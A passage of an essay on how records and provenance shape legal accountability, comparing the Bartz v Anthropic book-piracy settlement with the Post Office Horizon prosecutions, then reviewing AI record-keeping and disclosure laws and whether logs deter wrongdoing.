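| Activity | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Training Claude and its precursors on the books | Fair use |
| Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought | Fair use |
| Keeping pirated copies in a central library | No entitlement to do so |

If Anthropic had two digital copies of the same novel, one scanned from a paperback it had bought and the other from LibGen, the texts might look identical to a reader, and a model could learn the same things from either. Only their provenance would distinguish the lawful copy from the unlawful one.

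The authors didn't have to trace any of Claude's outputs to their books or show that an output had harmed them, which are the two hardest links to prove. The judge let them sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to books in the two downloaded collections, and MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025) notes that this applied whether or not Anthropic had used a book for training. Proof that a book had influenced Claude would not have helped much anyway, since the judge had ruled that the training was lawful. The owners also didn't have to prove lost sales, because US copyright law allows damages within a set range for each registered work.

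The authors did need to know which books Anthropic had taken, and the evidence came largely from the company:

- **The downloads.** The court's orders cite internal documents and a declaration by Anthropic's own expert. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), engineers had compared the two collections about a month before the second download, because the collections shared a lineage and had many books in common.
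- **The catalogues.** The law firm Benesch explains that Anthropic had downloaded metadata about the pirated books when it was looking for other training material of similar quality. The metadata included ISBNs and Amazon's equivalent, ASINs, which generally identify a single edition, and hash values that distinguish one file from another.
- **The list of titles.** Alsup ordered Anthropic to give the authors' lawyers the titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs by 1 August 2025, as Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025) reports. The lawyers had a further month to file a complete list of the books in the case.

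The lawyers could check this list against a record that Anthropic didn't control. Under the definition in the *Order on Final Approval* (2026), a book counted only if it had an ISBN or ASIN and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits.

*Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book. That implies roughly 500,000 books, or one for every 14 copies that Anthropic downloaded. Duplicates account for some of the difference, and books without an identifier or a timely registration account for more. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery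 ever in a copyright case and adds that several appeals followed the approval.

The case also shows how poor records can protect a defendant. Anthropic had copied a third pirated collection, Books3, but Alsup refused to let its rights holders sue as a group because the files came with less metadata, which would have made the titles and authors too difficult to identify. Those owners could still sue individually, but few authors can afford a lawsuit against a large company over one book.

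### Horizon

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its UK branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters ran many of these branches, and their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. If Horizon calculated that a branch should hold £5,500 and the till contained £5,000, the sub-postmaster owed £500.

Such a shortfall could mean somebody had taken £500 or the software had recorded a £500 payment twice. In both cases, Horizon would show the same expected total and the till would contain the same cash. To tell the two apart, someone had to look at how Horizon produced the total, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled that information.

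The law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that computers work correctly and produce accurate evidence unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government describes in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*.

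In database theory, the presumption would be called a valuation. The case against a sub-postmaster had the form *h*·*c*, meaning that it depended on both Horizon's total (*h*) and the cash count (*c*). The courts assumed that *h* was true, and a sub-postmaster could rebut the assumption only with evidence that the other side mostly held.

A computer can be very reliable and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a network of 10,000 branches, software faults create a false shortfall at 1% of branches each year, while 0.5% of sub-postmasters steal. There will be 100 false shortfalls and 50 real ones. The accounts are free of such faults at 99% of branches, but two thirds of the people with a shortfall are innocent. A general belief that computers work is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular shortfall is real.

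Hundreds of innocent people were convicted. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it investigated its own alleged losses and presented the evidence. Other prosecuting bodies relied on its help. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, and its reviews of these cases were still unfinished in July 2026.

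Other records eventually helped to clear people. After 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, were important evidence. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026) reports that, by 23 October 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed.

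The presumption is still in force, although most of those convictions have been overturned. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on reforming it. In a House of Lords debate on 10 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one member complained that the law still treated computer evidence as reliable "even though we know that it often is not". Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

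DIGIT reports the government's view that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. That is reasonable, but if prosecutors had to show that a system was reliable, they would at least have to produce some information about its faults, and a defendant would know what to ask for. Officials are also considering whether to treat ordinary messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. This seems sensible, because few people dispute that a phone displays the text it received, whereas Horizon calculated its total.

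### Why the outcomes differed

Anthropic's records led to compensation, while Horizon's led first to wrongful convictions and only later to redress. Four conditions account for much of the difference:

| Condition | Authors against Anthropic | Prosecutions of sub-postmasters | High Court case of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for an outsider | A judge ordered Anthropic to hand over its list of books | Defendants struggled to get records of faults | Claimants obtained Fujitsu's error records |
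| An independent check on the facts | Copyright registrations | None that the courts required | Experts examined the system for both sides |
| A named duty-holder | The company that had copied the books | The sub-postmaster, by contract | The Post Office |
| Power to impose a remedy | A federal court | A criminal court | A civil court, followed by Parliament |

The prosecutions met the last two conditions, because a contract named the person responsible and the court had the powers it needed. This made the false records more dangerous, since a court that can punish people but doesn't check the facts will act on whatever the computer produced. An organisation could repeat the mistake if it gives officials more power to act on AI logs without giving the people affected a way to challenge those logs.

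The independent check is also the condition that better provenance technology is least able to supply. If Horizon had signed every entry and attached a cryptographic proof to every total, prosecutors would have had more convincing evidence even where the totals were wrong, because such a proof shows only that the software ran as written, including its bugs.

For the refused benefits claim, access is the weakest point. The claimant could expose the error with a payslip, but first has to learn that the office relied on a figure of £9,000.

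### Duties to keep and disclose records

Anthropic and Fujitsu kept the records that mattered for reasons of their own. Newer laws require companies to create certain records or to produce them on demand:

| Law | Record | Who can obtain it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Automatic logs from high-risk systems | Public authorities, on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
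| EU AI Act, training data | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | Anyone | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| California's Assembly Bill 2013 | A summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system | Anyone | 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds | An injured person with a plausible claim, through a court | Products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |

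The AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so its logging duties cover them. The provider and the organisation that uses such a system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules.

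Six months is short for a record that may become evidence. A claimant who appeals straight away could wait longer than that for a hearing, and someone who discovers an error in an old decision may find the log has gone. The sub-postmasters needed records that were many years old. An office that expects disputes should keep its logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

The claimant can ask the office to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but the Act doesn't give her a right to the logs themselves. If the explanation mentions earnings of £9,000, she will have the information she most needs, but if it mentions only "income above the limit", she will have to ask again.

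**Training data.** The public summaries help outsiders find out that they may have a claim. In California, developers must state whether their datasets include copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data, which is close to the distinction that decided the Anthropic case. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content.

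Neither law requires a list of individual works. An author could learn from a summary that a developer had used a large collection of books, but would probably still need a court order to find out whether hers was among them. The summaries also depend on the developer's honesty, and a company that had knowingly used a pirate library would have a reason to describe it vaguely. California's law sets no penalty, so enforcement must rely on more general laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

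The EU's new Product Liability Directive does the most to make records lead to redress. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

An injured person first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

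- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during normal use.

The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

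Under the directive, a company that withholds its records has to prove that its product was not defective. The sub-postmasters were in the opposite position, because English courts presumed that the computer was right and required them to prove otherwise without access to it.

The directive would not help the benefits claimant, even if she lived in an EU country. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as a missed payment. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so she couldn't use it against whoever supplied the false payroll figure.

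A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and has since done so. People in the EU who lose money because of an AI decision therefore still depend mainly on national law, which varies by country.

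### Do unused records deter wrongdoing?

Courts will never look at most logs. Defenders of record-keeping can reply that a log may still be useful, since people behave better when they know somebody could check it.

A reliable log can deter cheating even if it is rarely read. Suppose a supplier could save £50,000 a year by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the benefits office approved. The penalty is £1 million, and there is a 10% chance each year that an auditor will investigate. With a reliable log, the auditor is certain to find proof, so the expected penalty is £100,000 a year and the supplier has no financial reason to cheat. Without a log, an investigation might succeed only one time in five, which would reduce the expected penalty to £20,000 and make cheating profitable.

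The argument holds only if the supplier cannot alter the log and believes that an audit might happen. It also applies mainly to deliberate choices. A clerk who types an extra zero isn't weighing the consequences, although someone who knows their name is attached to an entry might check it more carefully.

Direct evidence is thin. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 22% had seen employees change their behaviour after record-keeping began. Many of the changes were for the better, and one respondent said that colleagues had become "more careful" when they recorded customers' details. Only 11% of respondents said that an outside organisation had ever queried or challenged their records. So at least half of those who noticed a change in behaviour reported no such challenge, which fits the idea that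 records can change behaviour without outsiders using them.

But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people falsifying data on a large scale before an audit so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back afterwards. The survey shows that record-keeping affects what people do, but it doesn't show that record-keeping prevents harm, because it relied on respondents' impressions, had no comparison group and didn't measure wrongdoing.

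The two court cases offer little evidence that records deter misconduct. Anthropic's staff left a detailed trail while downloading books they knew were pirated. Fujitsu had records of known errors during years when the Post Office was still prosecuting people. In both cases, those responsible may have thought outsiders were unlikely to ever read the files. But the cases can't settle the matter, because a company deterred by its records would not have ended up in court.

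The $1.5 billion settlement may change how other developers estimate that risk. Some will take more care over where their data come from, but others could respond to the exclusion of Books3 by keeping less metadata. Whether records deter wrongdoing therefore depends partly on what happens to a company that has none. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, a manufacturer that can't produce evidence a court has ordered may face a presumption that its product is defective.
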